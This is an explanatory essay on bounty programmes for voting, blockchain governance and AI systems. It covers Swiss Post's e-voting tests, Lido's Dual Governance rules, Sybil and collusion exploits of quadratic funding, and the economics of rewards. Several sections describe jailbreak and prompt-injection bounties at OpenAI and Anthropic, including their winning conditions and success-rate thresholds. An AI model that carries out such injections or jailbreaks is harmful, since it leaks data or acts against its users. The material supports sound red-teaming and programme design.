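# Paying people to break voting, governance and AI decision systems: how bounty programmes are run and what the exploits show

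## What these programmes are and why designers use them

A bounty programme is an offer to pay outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in a system, under rules the organiser publishes beforehand. Some programmes last a few weeks and others have no end date. Software companies have run them since the 1990s, mostly to find security holes in browsers and websites. Election authorities, blockchain organisations and AI companies have since applied the idea to decision systems, meaning tools or rules that turn people's inputs into a decision that binds them or that somebody acts on. Examples include an online ballot server, a vote among the holders of a blockchain organisation's tokens, and an AI agent with authority to spend money.

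Organisers pay for exploits, and the people who search for them are called hunters. An exploit is a demonstrated sequence of moves that makes the system break a property its designers meant it to keep. In a ballot, one such property is that nobody can change a vote after the voter has cast it. Pointing out that the server runs old software does not count as an exploit unless the hunter also changes a cast vote on that server.

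Red teaming is a closed version of the same exercise. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", so the organisation knows who is attacking it. In a public intrusion test, anyone may attack a copy of the system for a fixed period. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that a public test is worth adding to the one an accredited body already performs because far more people take part. If the organiser pays them for what they find, the test is in effect a short bounty programme. Some organisers run a test alongside a standing offer of rewards, as Swiss Post did in July 2026, according to Dauner (2026) in *Ensuring greater security*.

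### A short history

The idea goes back at least to 1983, when a Silicon Valley startup called Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. ("Bug" was the car's nickname, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bounties Mount for Bugs*.) This was more advertising than testing. Hunter & Ready told readers not to feel bad if no bug turned up in their driveway: "There isn't one in your operating system either." Few companies copied the offer, according to Duo's oral history of the early bounties, *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*.

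Netscape offered cash in October 1995 for security bugs in a test version of its browser. The prize was up to $1,000, depending on how serious the bug was, and only the first person to report it won (Newsbytes, *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"*, 1995). Both rules are still common. The Mozilla Foundation followed in August 2004 with an offer of $500 for each critical bug (Mozilla, *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities*, 2004).

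Google began with its own browser in January 2010, crediting Mozilla's example in Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010). In November it extended the offer to live websites such as YouTube. The Register knew of no other company paying cash for flaws in its sites (*Google calls bug bounty hunters to YouTube, Blogger*, 2010). Hunters were now working on machines that served real users, so Google told them to attack only their own accounts. It banned denial-of-service attacks (flooding a site until it stops responding), physical attacks and social engineering (tricking people instead of machines). Staff had guessed that they would get about ten valid reports in the first week, and 43 reports arrived. Most of the early reporters had never sent the company a bug before, according to Google's *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* (2012).

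From 2012 the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd administered bounty programmes for organisations that did not want to run their own. The US Department of Defense used HackerOne for "Hack the Pentagon" in 2016. In 2018 Facebook, which already paid for reports of flaws in its own code, also began paying for reports of apps that leaked users' data.

Public testing spread to decision systems piecemeal. Washington, D.C., invited the public to attack a trial ballot server in 2010, and Swiss Post opened its e-voting system to attack in 2019. Blockchain organisations put their voting rules and treasuries into public code, where a flaw can be worth millions to whoever finds it. In 2022 the network Optimism paid a hunter $2 million for finding a flaw that allowed unlimited creation of currency, according to Consensys Diligence's *Why Your Web3 Project Needs A Bug Bounty Program*. Twitter's 2021 contest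 rewarded demonstrations of bias in an image-cropping algorithm, so entrants were testing for fairness rather than security. AI companies run programmes too, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms with recent ones.

### Bounties and hired audits

An organisation can also hire a named firm to audit its system. The firm reviews agreed material and is paid an agreed fee whether or not it finds anything. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) describes the usual blockchain audit, in which auditors read one snapshot of the source code against a defined scope. They do not check who holds the signing keys or how people might manipulate the organisation's votes after the audit ends.

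Beyer compared 23,818 published audit findings from 22 firms with 218 real incidents that cost about $7.76 billion. Stolen keys and phishing account for about 44% of the losses but hardly appear in the findings. Five attacks on governance cost another $206 million. In 105 of the incidents, the project had already had at least one public audit. The findings and incidents come from different sets of systems, so the comparison can't show how often audits miss flaws. The general picture is still believable, especially because Beyer works for an audit firm.

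A bounty programme pays hunters only when they find a flaw, and they choose where to look and for how long. Wang and colleagues, who studied Google's programmes from inside the company, report that Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. A bounty can also run all year, while an audit usually comes before a launch or an upgrade.

Consensys Diligence, which sells audits, lists serious drawbacks to bounty programmes. Somebody has to read large numbers of worthless reports, and a criminal may find the flaw before an honest hunter does. The organiser also cannot tell whether anyone has examined a particular part of the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore treats bounties at AI companies as a complement to hired penetration tests, in which professionals simulate a break-in.

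A bounty does not automatically cover what an audit leaves out, either. Its scope is the list of components, attack types and effects for which the organiser will pay. Google banned social engineering in 2010, and Swiss Post's 2019 test paid nothing for it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery explains that this was because such a test cannot realistically simulate people's errors. Phishing, one of the largest causes of loss in Beyer's data, would have been out of scope in both.

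Money also changes what people do with flaws they already know about. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, told Duo that he had prepared two attacks on Apple's browser for the hacking contest Pwn2Own, but the organisers then limited each entrant to one win. He kept the second attack because he would not sell it to criminals and saw little personal gain in reporting it to Apple. It still worked a year later, and he used it to win again. Other people may well have had the same attack in the meantime. Pedram Amini, who ran early schemes for buying flaws, remembered three researchers in different parts of the world sending in the same bug at around the same time.

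*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, distinguishes two benefits. The reward leads some would-be attackers to report flaws instead, and outsiders take over part of the firm's own search. In the model, a bounty improves security overall but can lead the remaining attackers to search harder.

### The formal model and the moves outside it

All of this also applies to ordinary software such as web browsers, but decision systems have a further source of trouble. Their designers often reason from a formal model, which specifies who takes part, what moves they can make and what each move leads to. A proof that a voting rule works applies only to the model. Real participants may have a move that the model leaves out, called an unformalised strategy, and the proof doesn't cover what happens when they use it.

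Quadratic funding is a good example because the mathematics is short. It is a rule for sharing out a pot of matching money among projects that many people benefit from, and Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is what the first person gives, and so on, and S is the sum inside the brackets. The matching pot covers the difference between F and what people gave. If person i gives one more unit, the project's funding rises by about S/√cᵢ. She keeps giving until the last unit brings her one unit of benefit, which happens when her benefit from an extra unit of funding equals √cᵢ/S. Across all contributors, these benefits add up to S/S, or 1. An extra unit of funding is then worth one unit to the group, which is the economist's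 condition for the right amount of spending.

If one donor gives 100, the project receives (√100)² = 100, with no match. If she splits the same 100 equally among four accounts, the project receives (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400, 300 of it from the matching pot. If the project is her own, she keeps all 400. With n accounts the project receives 100n, so the only limits are the size of the pot and the trouble of opening accounts.

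The proof is correct, but it assumes that each contribution comes from a different person, and the formula provides no way to check that each account belongs to one person. Buterin and colleagues state this assumption when they set up the model, and later warn that without fraud control the scheme becomes a money pump.

They also work through a cheaper version, which pays only a fraction α of the quadratic amount and adds (1 − α) times the plain sum of contributions. They calculate that with α at 0.1, a person posing as 20 people and giving x under each name pays 20x and gets 40x back, and that the break-even point is ten identities. But they leave out the second term, which adds another 18x. With that term included, posing as two people is enough to make a profit at any α above zero.

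*Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that no formula for weighting votes by account balance can fix this. The paper's target is quadratic voting, a related rule in which a wallet (a blockchain account) holding *w* tokens casts √*w* votes, so that rich holders count for less. The core of the argument is that if a wallet holding *m* tokens has any votes at all, someone with *a* tokens can fill about *a*/*m* such wallets and collect the votes of each, so voting power again grows in proportion to wealth.

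Charging for each extra wallet does not stop attackers from gaining votes under quadratic voting by splitting their tokens. If each extra wallet costs c tokens, an attacker with A tokens can get at most A/(2√c) votes, which is still proportional to A. Bennett and colleagues replayed real Uniswap proposals as if the organisation used quadratic voting, and estimated that about $75,000 would capture a $300 million vote. The same money in a single wallet would buy less than half a percent of the votes needed. These attacks are modelled, with per-wallet costs as the only obstacle. Checking that each voter is a distinct person would change the result, but the vote's security would then depend on that check, which hunters can attack.

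Even with a perfect identity check, voters can manipulate the result by colluding. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines an Optimism programme in which voters cannot split their votes among many wallets. Two voters who favour different projects can still agree to support both. If each has a budget T and puts half on each project, each project gets 2√(T/2) votes, which is √2 times the √T it would have got if each voter had backed only their favourite.

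Buterin and colleagues expect pacts of this sort to be unstable in quadratic funding. In their example, 100 people agree to give $1,000 each to a joint project and share $1 million, but a member who secretly gives nothing ends up $801 better off than one who keeps the agreement. The pact holds if the group can monitor its members and punish cheats. Whether collusion appears to pay therefore depends on how many further moves, such as monitoring and punishment, the analyst considers.

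### Bitcoin as a game within a game

Something similar happened in a dispute over bitcoin. Miners compete to add blocks of payments to the currency's public record and earn new coins when they succeed. Theorists had found ways for a miner to earn more by departing from the default software, yet nobody appeared to have used them. *Bitcoin is a game within a game*, a 2015 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, tries to explain why.

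If miners can only choose between mining strategies, a miner can profit by departing from the default. Defenders of bitcoin responded by adding investors to the game. They argued that catching a miner cheating would frighten investors and lower the price, so the miner's expensive hardware would lose value and cheating would lose money. According to the post, this argument is valid, but miners do attack one another's machines, which ought to frighten investors too. Another defence adds the developers, who would notice an attack and release an update that defeats it. Each side reasoned correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions because they considered different moves.

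The post proposes treating this as two games, one inside the other. Programs play the inner game within minutes, and a mathematician can write down every move. People play the outer game by selling coins or rewriting the programs. They move slowly, and their choices are "hopeless to try to precisely model mathematically". For example, a miner might pay for something and then build a longer version of the record that leaves out the payment. Bitcoin's software follows the longest version, so the theft succeeds in the inner game, but in the outer game developers can decide to reject that version. Freedom to Tinker conjectures that responses like this could make cheating unprofitable, which would fit the absence of attacks at the time.

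A bounty programme can settle only part of such a dispute. A hunter can show that the software accepts a move, often on a copy where no investor sells and no developer steps in. Whether the move would be profitable in the live system remains a judgement about the outer game, which can make an attack harder or easier. If the post is right, people outside the model protected bitcoin, but in quadratic funding the extra accounts come from outside the model.

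## Writing the rules: what counts as a break, who may try, and on what copy of the system

The rules of a bounty programme should be precise enough to settle a disagreement between a hunter and an organiser about a report. "Rig the vote" is too vague. The organiser has to list the properties that the system must keep and describe, for each one, what a hunter must do to show that it has failed.

Swiss Post's standing bounty for its e-voting system defines a break well. Swiss law requires a way to check that the system recorded each vote as the voter intended and counted it as recorded (Swiss Federal Chancellery, *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, 2022). Swiss Post turns this requirement and ballot secrecy into scenarios that earn special rewards. The highest reward is for changing votes or the count without voters, auditors or the system's own proofs revealing it. Hunters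 get less if voters would miss the change but a trusted auditor would catch it. Learning from the server how somebody voted and storing a vote that nobody can decrypt also count.

The designers' formal model is part of the rules, because each attack scenario has to work under the trust assumptions set out in the Chancellery's ordinance on electronic voting. For example, the system relies on four control components, and Swiss Post pays nothing for an attack that needs all four to be dishonest, even if the attack would break the election.

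### Lido's rule sheet

Lido is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that lets people earn income from helping to run the network. They deposit ether, the network's currency, and receive tokens called stETH in return. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on how to run the service, and they might approve something that harms stETH holders. Lido therefore put a system called Dual Governance between the votes and the contracts, the programs that hold the money and carry out decisions. According to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, stETH holders can lock their tokens in an escrow contract to delay or block a change until they have left safely. If they lock more than 10% of all stETH, they trigger a "rage quit", and the vote can't take effect until they have withdrawn their ether.

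In July 2025 a hunter reported a flaw in the rage-quit procedure, and Lido's contributors considered a special bounty on the repaired contracts, according to Lido's *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)*. A two-week competition on Dual Governance opened on 29 July, covering 12 contracts and 3,262 lines of code. Immunefi, a platform that runs bounties for blockchain projects, published the rules in Immunefi's *Bug Bounty Comp* (2025). They give each effect a severity, which is a grade for how much harm it could do:

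| Severity | Effects on decisions and control | Effects on money |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Altering a vote's result so that its effect changes; miscounting the signatures that a shared account needs | Stealing users' funds; freezing them permanently; making Lido insolvent |
| High | Stopping people from taking part in governance when they have the right to; gaining an owner's or administrator's powers; using privileged functions that lack an access check | Stealing or permanently freezing unclaimed earnings; freezing funds temporarily |
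| Medium | | Griefing (harming others for no profit) that costs victims only transaction fees, if the fix requires changing or pausing a contract |

Four of these effects are Lido's additions to Immunefi's standard severity scale for contracts: the miscounted signatures and all three high-severity effects on decisions and control. An organiser should make such additions when the system makes decisions as well as holding money.

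Lido also named the three attacks that worried it most: blocking the execution of decisions indefinitely, preventing a rage quit from finishing, and carrying out a proposal before the enforced delay had passed. Only the failed rage quit has an obvious place in the table, because it would freeze people's funds. Skipping the delay leaves the result of the vote intact but carries it out before anyone can leave. A hunter would probably have to present this as a missing access check, which is rated high, or show that it led to theft. A hunter who blocked execution could argue that failing to carry out a vote alters its result, which is rated critical, or could settle for griefing, which is rated medium.

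This ambiguity matters most when the organiser sticks to the letter of the rules. Lido promised to do so in its next competition, on a system called V3, in November and December 2025, under a policy that Immunefi calls "primacy of rules". Writing one paid effect for each attack on the list of worries would have been an easy way to avoid the ambiguity.

Every report in the August competition needed a proof of concept, a working demonstration that lets someone else reproduce the exploit. This requirement keeps out a lot of speculation. The Ethereum Foundation also discards reports without a proof of concept. OpenAI's engineers value a reliable demonstration because it isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could use it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

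However, some strategies are hard to demonstrate in code. Two voters who agree to support each other's projects, as in the Optimism example, use the software as intended. Swiss Post accepts written attacks on its protocol and specification, even without evidence that they would work on the current system, as long as the hunter documents at least a hypothetical effect. This seems the better rule for a voting scheme, although somebody then has to judge the argument.

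Lido's sheet also links to a list of known risks and limitations, last updated on 17 June, so hunters can see what Lido will not pay for. Under the V3 rules, the list includes problems that Lido knew about and had chosen not to fix. A hunter who reported a problem that Lido knew about but had not published could still collect the reward. This is a good rule because an organiser could otherwise reject any report by claiming to have known already, and hunters could not check the claim.

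The last difficulty is what to assume about how the organiser would respond to an attack. Lido has an emergency committee that can switch Dual Governance off, so Lido could answer many reports by promising that the committee would step in. Immunefi asks organisers to state beforehand which emergency actions they might cite as a reason to downgrade a valid report. Its standards also bar organisers from citing a rescue that is infeasible or would need unconventional action.

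Lido's rules for thefts allow for the time Lido would have to respond. If Lido can pause or upgrade the faulty contract, the first theft counts in full towards the funds at risk. A repeat counts for 25% less for every 300 blocks, or about an hour, that the attacker needs after the first, so a repeat four hours later adds nothing. This discount is a small formal model of what Freedom to Tinker called the outer game, and it depends on a guess about how fast people at Lido would react.

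### Winning conditions for AI systems

OpenAI's biology bounty has a much narrower winning condition. It covers jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce material its safeguards should block. For the round that opened in April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a fixed set on biology safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat in the Codex Desktop app without triggering moderation.

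The advantage is that everyone faces the same test and can tell whether they have passed. But the test is a small sample of what OpenAI presumably cares about, which is whether someone can get dangerous help from the model. A person who needs a different prompt for each question gets the same five answers as someone who uses one prompt for all of them. The 2025 round, for GPT-5, had ten questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) included a separate prize for the first team to answer them all with several prompts. In 2026 such a team could get only a discretionary award for a "partial win".

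The changes also make rounds hard to compare. A prompt that passes five questions in 2026 may be a weaker result than one that passed ten in 2025, or a stronger one if the new questions are harder. OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme in July 2026, and GPT-5.6 has been the only model in scope since 27 July.

Anthropic also pays for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a wide range of prompts. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* limits the subject to biological threats and gives accepted hunters a set of harmful questions. Anthropic grades the model's answers on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". This captures partial failures that a pass mark would miss, but hunters can't work out beforehand what a result is worth.

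OpenAI opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It mainly covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites. Hunters can earn a reward for prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it and treat it as an instruction. The text must make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). For other harmful actions by an agent, hunters must show "plausible and material harm". Jailbreaks are out of scope.

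The 50% threshold excludes flukes, but also unreliable attacks that are easy to repeat. If an injection works 10% of the time and an attacker tries it on 20 agents, the chance of hijacking at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the attempts are independent.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts either. An injection with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least half of 10 trials, but only about a 10% chance of succeeding in at least half of 50. An organiser who sets a required success rate should also set the number of trials, and preferably count every one, so that a hunter can't keep restarting until a good run comes up.

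### Choosing what hunters attack

The most realistic target is the live system. In 2022 the Swiss government first used its central bounty programme on live systems, starting with the federal administration's login service, according to *Bug bounty programme carried out for the Confederation's eIAM central access system* (2022) by the country's cybersecurity centre, the NCSC. The centre reports that 32 invited hackers took part over six weeks.

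Hunters testing a live system have to avoid anything that might hurt real users, as Google's 2010 rules required. They will therefore not find attacks that work only by overloading the service or corrupting other people's data. The problem is worse for an election, because a successful test would change a real vote.

Swiss Post builds a second system for its public intrusion tests. *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (Swiss Post, 2024) describes it as an exact copy of the production environment. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports that hunters in the July 2026 test could go through the entire voting process on such a copy. Hunters can attack the copy far more freely than a real ballot, but it has no voters who might ignore a warning and no officials under pressure to announce a result.

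Bounty programmes for blockchain systems usually have hunters test on a local fork, a private copy of the blockchain that runs on the hunter's own computer. Lido banned tests on the main Ethereum network and on public test networks. Immunefi's *Why You Should Never Test Exploits on Mainnet or Public Testnets* gives two reasons to avoid these networks. Everyone can see transactions on a public network, so a criminal or an automated program could copy the exploit before anyone fixes the flaw. Contracts also depend on one another, so a test that looks harmless can have unpredictable effects. Immunefi permanently bans hunters who test on these networks.

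A fork reproduces the contracts exactly, but the hunter acts as every participant. She can give herself 10% of all stETH and start a rage quit, which is useful for finding errors in the code. She can't learn from the fork whether anyone could obtain that many tokens, what it would cost, or how other holders would respond when they saw it happening. Lido also forbade tests involving price feeds and other organisations' contracts, so attacks that rely on those were hard to demonstrate.

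A simulation, like Bennett and colleagues' replay of Uniswap votes, replaces the system with a model of it. Simulations are inexpensive, and an organiser can run them before the system is built. But participants can only make the moves that the programmer included, so a simulation is unlikely to reveal moves that the designers overlooked.

AI companies can let hunters test the real product or a close copy. Anthropic gives them free access to a version with the same model and safeguards as its latest, most advanced public system. OpenAI's biology bounty uses the product itself. In both cases the hunters have permission, so a successful jailbreak doesn't show whether the company would notice a stranger doing the same thing and close the account.

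Organisers can combine these settings. Swiss Post publishes its code so that hunters can run a whole simulated election on their own machines at any time of year, and it also opens the copied servers for a few weeks. The local version helps hunters find errors in the cryptography, but they can find mistakes in the server setup only on the copied servers. Organisers should not change a target while hunters are testing it. Lido promised to freeze the code during its V3 competition, since otherwise a hunter might spend a week on an exploit only for an update to remove it before she could report it.

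### Who may take part and what they may see

The bounty programme for swiyu, Switzerland's electronic identity system, started with selected hunters and later opened to everyone. Swiyu includes a phone app that stores a person's national electronic ID. Such an ID could provide the identity check that quadratic funding lacks.

The private phase started in July 2025. Before the programme opened to everyone on 15 April 2026, invited hunters found 12 vulnerabilities (one high-severity, six medium and five low), according to the Swiss government's *swiyu bug bounty programme now open to the public* (2026). The public phase covers the test version of the apps, the registries behind them and how the system implements open standards for issuing and checking credentials, according to Biometric Update's *Switzerland opens Swiyu bug bounty program to public*.

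Starting privately gives the organiser time to fix easy problems and learn how to handle reports before strangers start sending them. Swiss Post had also started privately with e-voting, inviting more than 1,500 hunters over nine months and receiving 39 reports, according to its *Results from the private bug bounty programme*. Two of the reports concerned the cryptography and earned €47,500 of the €49,450 it paid out. One came from Thomas Haines and the other from Véronique Cortier, Alexandre Debant and Pierrick Gaudry of the French research laboratory LORIA. Seven others led to small improvements in the servers or code. For a system like this, attracting a few people who can read a cryptographic protocol matters more than inviting a large number of hunters without that skill.

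An organiser can also mix open and selected entry. In its July 2026 test, Swiss Post let anyone attack and gave 20 selected testers wider options. It received 85 reports and confirmed six. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) records that hunters sent 26 reports the year before and Swiss Post paid for one. The extra access may have contributed to the increase, but participation also rose, from 2,600 internet addresses to 5,479, and Dauner does not report which group made the findings.

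Vetting is hard to avoid in the biology bounties because the hunters see dangerous questions and, if they succeed, dangerous answers. OpenAI invites biology testers it already trusts and reviews applications from others. Anthropic also requires an application. Vetting makes the group of attackers smaller and less varied, and the company whose safeguards they are testing chooses them.

Most organisers also exclude insiders. Lido's V3 rules bar employees, past and present contributors, and auditors who worked on the review, any of whom might have planted a flaw or kept quiet about one. But Lido did not ask hunters to prove their identity. An insider could presumably have entered under another name or passed the exploit to a friend. Identity checks would make this harder but would also put off hunters who prefer to stay anonymous, like the one who reported the rage-quit flaw in July.

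The organiser must also decide how much of the system to reveal. For e-voting, Swiss law largely settles this. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) requires cantons to publish the source code, the documentation, instructions that let experts run the system themselves, and evidence that the executable programs were built from that code. Everything must be free to download without registration, in good time before the system goes into use.

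According to the Chancellery's explanatory report, publishing Swiss Post's code in 2019 led to the discovery of serious flaws that earlier certifications had missed. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reports that researchers found one of them by reading the code while the public intrusion test was under way. In response, the 2022 revision of the rules made both a bounty programme and wider disclosure mandatory.

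AI companies reveal much less. Anthropic treats details of its safeguards as confidential, and hunters in both companies' biology bounties have to work largely by trial and error. An ordinary misuser would be in a similar position. An attacker who had stolen the model or its documentation would know more, so these bounties are poor evidence of what that attacker could do.

### Legal protection and secrecy

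Breaking into a computer is usually a crime, so hunters need a safe harbour, which is a promise that the organiser will not take legal action against people who test within the rules. Swiss Post treats testing within its rules as authorised access under the Swiss Penal Code and names the relevant articles. If somebody else brings a case against a hunter who followed the rules, Swiss Post can't stop it but will tell the authorities that the hunter complied.

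People who look for flaws in the Swiss e-voting system are also protected by law. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's ordinance lets anyone study the code and publish what they find. The code's owner may ask them to wait until a certain date before publishing, but can take those who ignore the request to court only if they have used the code commercially or in a working product. Swiss Post can still exclude anyone who ignores the request from the programme. This legal protection is stronger than a company's own promise because Swiss Post cannot withdraw it after an embarrassing report.

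Lido's bounty covers flaws that hunters report before any attack. Its separate *Safe Harbor* policy lets outsiders step in to rescue funds while an attack is under way, provided they return everything they rescue. The policy is a civil contract and gives rescuers no immunity from prosecution, regulators or claims by third parties.

Rules on publication vary even more. Swiss Post publishes every finding it accepts, with a summary and comments, and the swiyu programme publishes results every quarter. Lido required hunters in its August 2025 competition to get approval before publishing. In its V3 competition, they could publish once Lido had fixed and paid for a bug, or had rejected the report. When hunters publish rejected reports, outsiders can judge whether the rejections were fair.

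The AI biology bounties, by contrast, let participants disclose very little. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it. They need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or to reveal the test questions, the safeguards or who else took part. Anthropic may publish anything participants submit.

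Organisers have good reason to keep the methods secret, because a working jailbreak may be useful against other models and the answers are dangerous in themselves. The reason for also withholding how many people tried, for how long, and how many succeeded is less clear. Those numbers would not help anyone build a weapon, and without them an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard held because it was strong or because few people entered the bounty.

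Some AI researchers want protection that does not depend on joining a company's programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' policies, summarises their proposals. The proposals include legal protection for people who report flaws, a standard way of reporting them and a relay to pass reports along the supply chain. The relay matters because many AI products are built on another company's model. Someone who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may not know whether the shop or the model's developer can fix it. The proposals also cover bias and misuse, which ordinary security policies often leave out.

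### What exclusions do to the results

Every programme excludes some attacks, often for good reasons. Phishing tests would deceive real employees, and denial-of-service attacks could take down a service that people need. But hunters have little reason to look for weaknesses that earn no bounty, so the exclusions largely determine which weaknesses a programme can find.

Exclusions that repeat the designers' assumptions need the most care. Immunefi recommends that blockchain projects exclude "basic economic and governance attacks", such as taking over a system by acquiring 51% of the power in it. Its default list also excludes Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, and risks from a few people holding too much control. Each project chooses which exclusions to adopt, but a quadratic funding scheme that adopted them all would pay nothing to a hunter who split her donation among several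 accounts.

Swiss Post excludes attacks that use quantum computers or infiltrate the office that prints voting material. This is reasonable for a programme that tests whether the system works when its assumptions hold, but somebody else then has to test the assumptions, for instance by inspecting the printing office.

Piao and colleagues provide the best evidence on exclusions at AI companies. They took 264 companies from the product lists of the research firm Gartner and searched for a published policy on reporting flaws. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reports, 40% offered bounties, 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI.

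The researchers then examined which flaws those 48 companies accepted. Policies almost always included attacks defined by ordinary security damage, such as reading another customer's data. Prompt injection was in scope in ten of 14 mentions, jailbreaks in three of 11, harmful or insecure output in ten of 22, and hallucination (when a model makes things up) in one of seven. These numbers are small, and companies that don't mention AI may still accept such reports under their general rules.

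Eight of the companies wanted to see a demonstrable security effect, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for the product. Five objected that reports of this kind can't be reproduced reliably, and two said there was nothing to patch. Reporting a success rate over a fixed number of trials would answer the objection about reproducibility. The objection that there is nothing to patch is harder to answer, because bounties developed around bugs that engineers can fix. But an organiser who wants to know how a system fails can still learn from a flaw it can't fix.

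Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident data come largely from press reports, which probably overstate the share of misinformation, but the gap is still large. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered some form of legal safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

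Companies change these terms quickly. The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in 2025 and listed only Anthropic as running a bounty on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its GPT-5 biology bounty that August. Piao and colleagues, whose data end the same month, quote OpenAI's view that bounties are a poor fit for problems with models because these can't be fixed directly. By March 2026 OpenAI was paying for some of these problems through the Safety Bug Bounty, but it still kept jailbreaks for its private programmes. Pogorelec reports that in November it announced short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features.

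An organiser can soften the effect of exclusions by allowing reports that fit no category. OpenAI considers these case by case if a flaw leads directly to user harm and a specific step would fix it. Eight of the companies in the vendor study had a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems. For a decision system, such a channel should also accept attacks that break the designers' assumptions, and the organiser should record them even when it pays nothing.

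## Setting the rewards

A hunter has to decide whether a search is worth her time before she knows whether there is anything to find. If q is her chance of payment, R is the reward and C is what the search costs her, the search pays on average when

q × R > C

Suppose she expects to spend 80 hours and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, so C is $4,000. With a 5% chance of payment, she needs a reward of at least $4,000 ÷ 0.05, or $80,000. A hunter who can't afford to lose two weeks' income will want more, and one who mainly wants a reputation will accept less.

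The organiser can influence every term. The chance of payment, q, depends on whether the system has a flaw, whether the researcher finds it, whether she reports it first and whether the organiser agrees that it counts. If clearer rules raise q from 5% to 10%, the reward she needs falls to $40,000. Publishing the code, as Swiss law requires for e-voting, lowers her cost, C, while demanding a working proof of concept raises it. A few contests, such as the AI game Freysa, also charge for each attempt.

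### Competition between hunters

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. If n hunters search independently and each has a chance p of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each hunter is equally likely to be first, so each one's chance of payment is

q = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

With p at 10% and a search cost of $4,000, this gives:

| Hunters | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Each hunter's chance of payment | Reward each hunter needs | Average number of duplicate reports |
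|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $40,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% | about $61,000 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 99% | 2% | about $201,000 | 4 |

The formula also gives the number of hunters a reward can support. At $80,000, about 16 hunters can join before each one's chance of payment falls to 5%. Together they have an 81% chance of finding the flaw. Doubling the reward to $160,000 supports about 39 hunters and raises that chance to 98%.

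An open programme gives the organiser a good chance that somebody finds the flaw, but gives each hunter little reason to spend weeks looking. In an invited programme, the organiser can tell ten people that each has only nine rivals, which makes a long search more attractive. The incentive depends on how many people could find the particular flaw. In Swiss Post's private e-voting programme, anyone able to analyse the cryptographic protocol probably had only a handful of real competitors.

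Public programmes also bring more reports to read. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports.

AI tools make searches cheaper. If an AI agent cuts a search from 80 hours to eight, C falls to $400 plus the cost of running the agent. If we ignore that extra cost, an $80,000 reward can now support 200 hunters. About 20 of them would find the flaw, and 19 of those would earn nothing. The formula also assumes that hunters search independently, which is less plausible if they all use the same AI model and it tends to miss the same flaws.

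### How hunters respond to crowds and prices

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew as the number of hunters to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs reported. Doubling the number of hunters in a given programme might not have the same effect, because systems with many bugs probably attract more hunters. The data came from records of rewards, which apparently leave out people who searched and found nothing.

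More usefully, they found that a hunter's chance of reaching her kth bug in one programme fell in proportion to k^−1.85, while her total reward rose only as k^1.40. The product of the two falls as k increases, so she had less and less reason to stay. Across all programmes, the product rose slightly, so hunters did better by moving between them. Discoveries in a typical programme also declined with time since launch, in proportion to t^−0.4, so week 32 would bring a quarter as many as week one.

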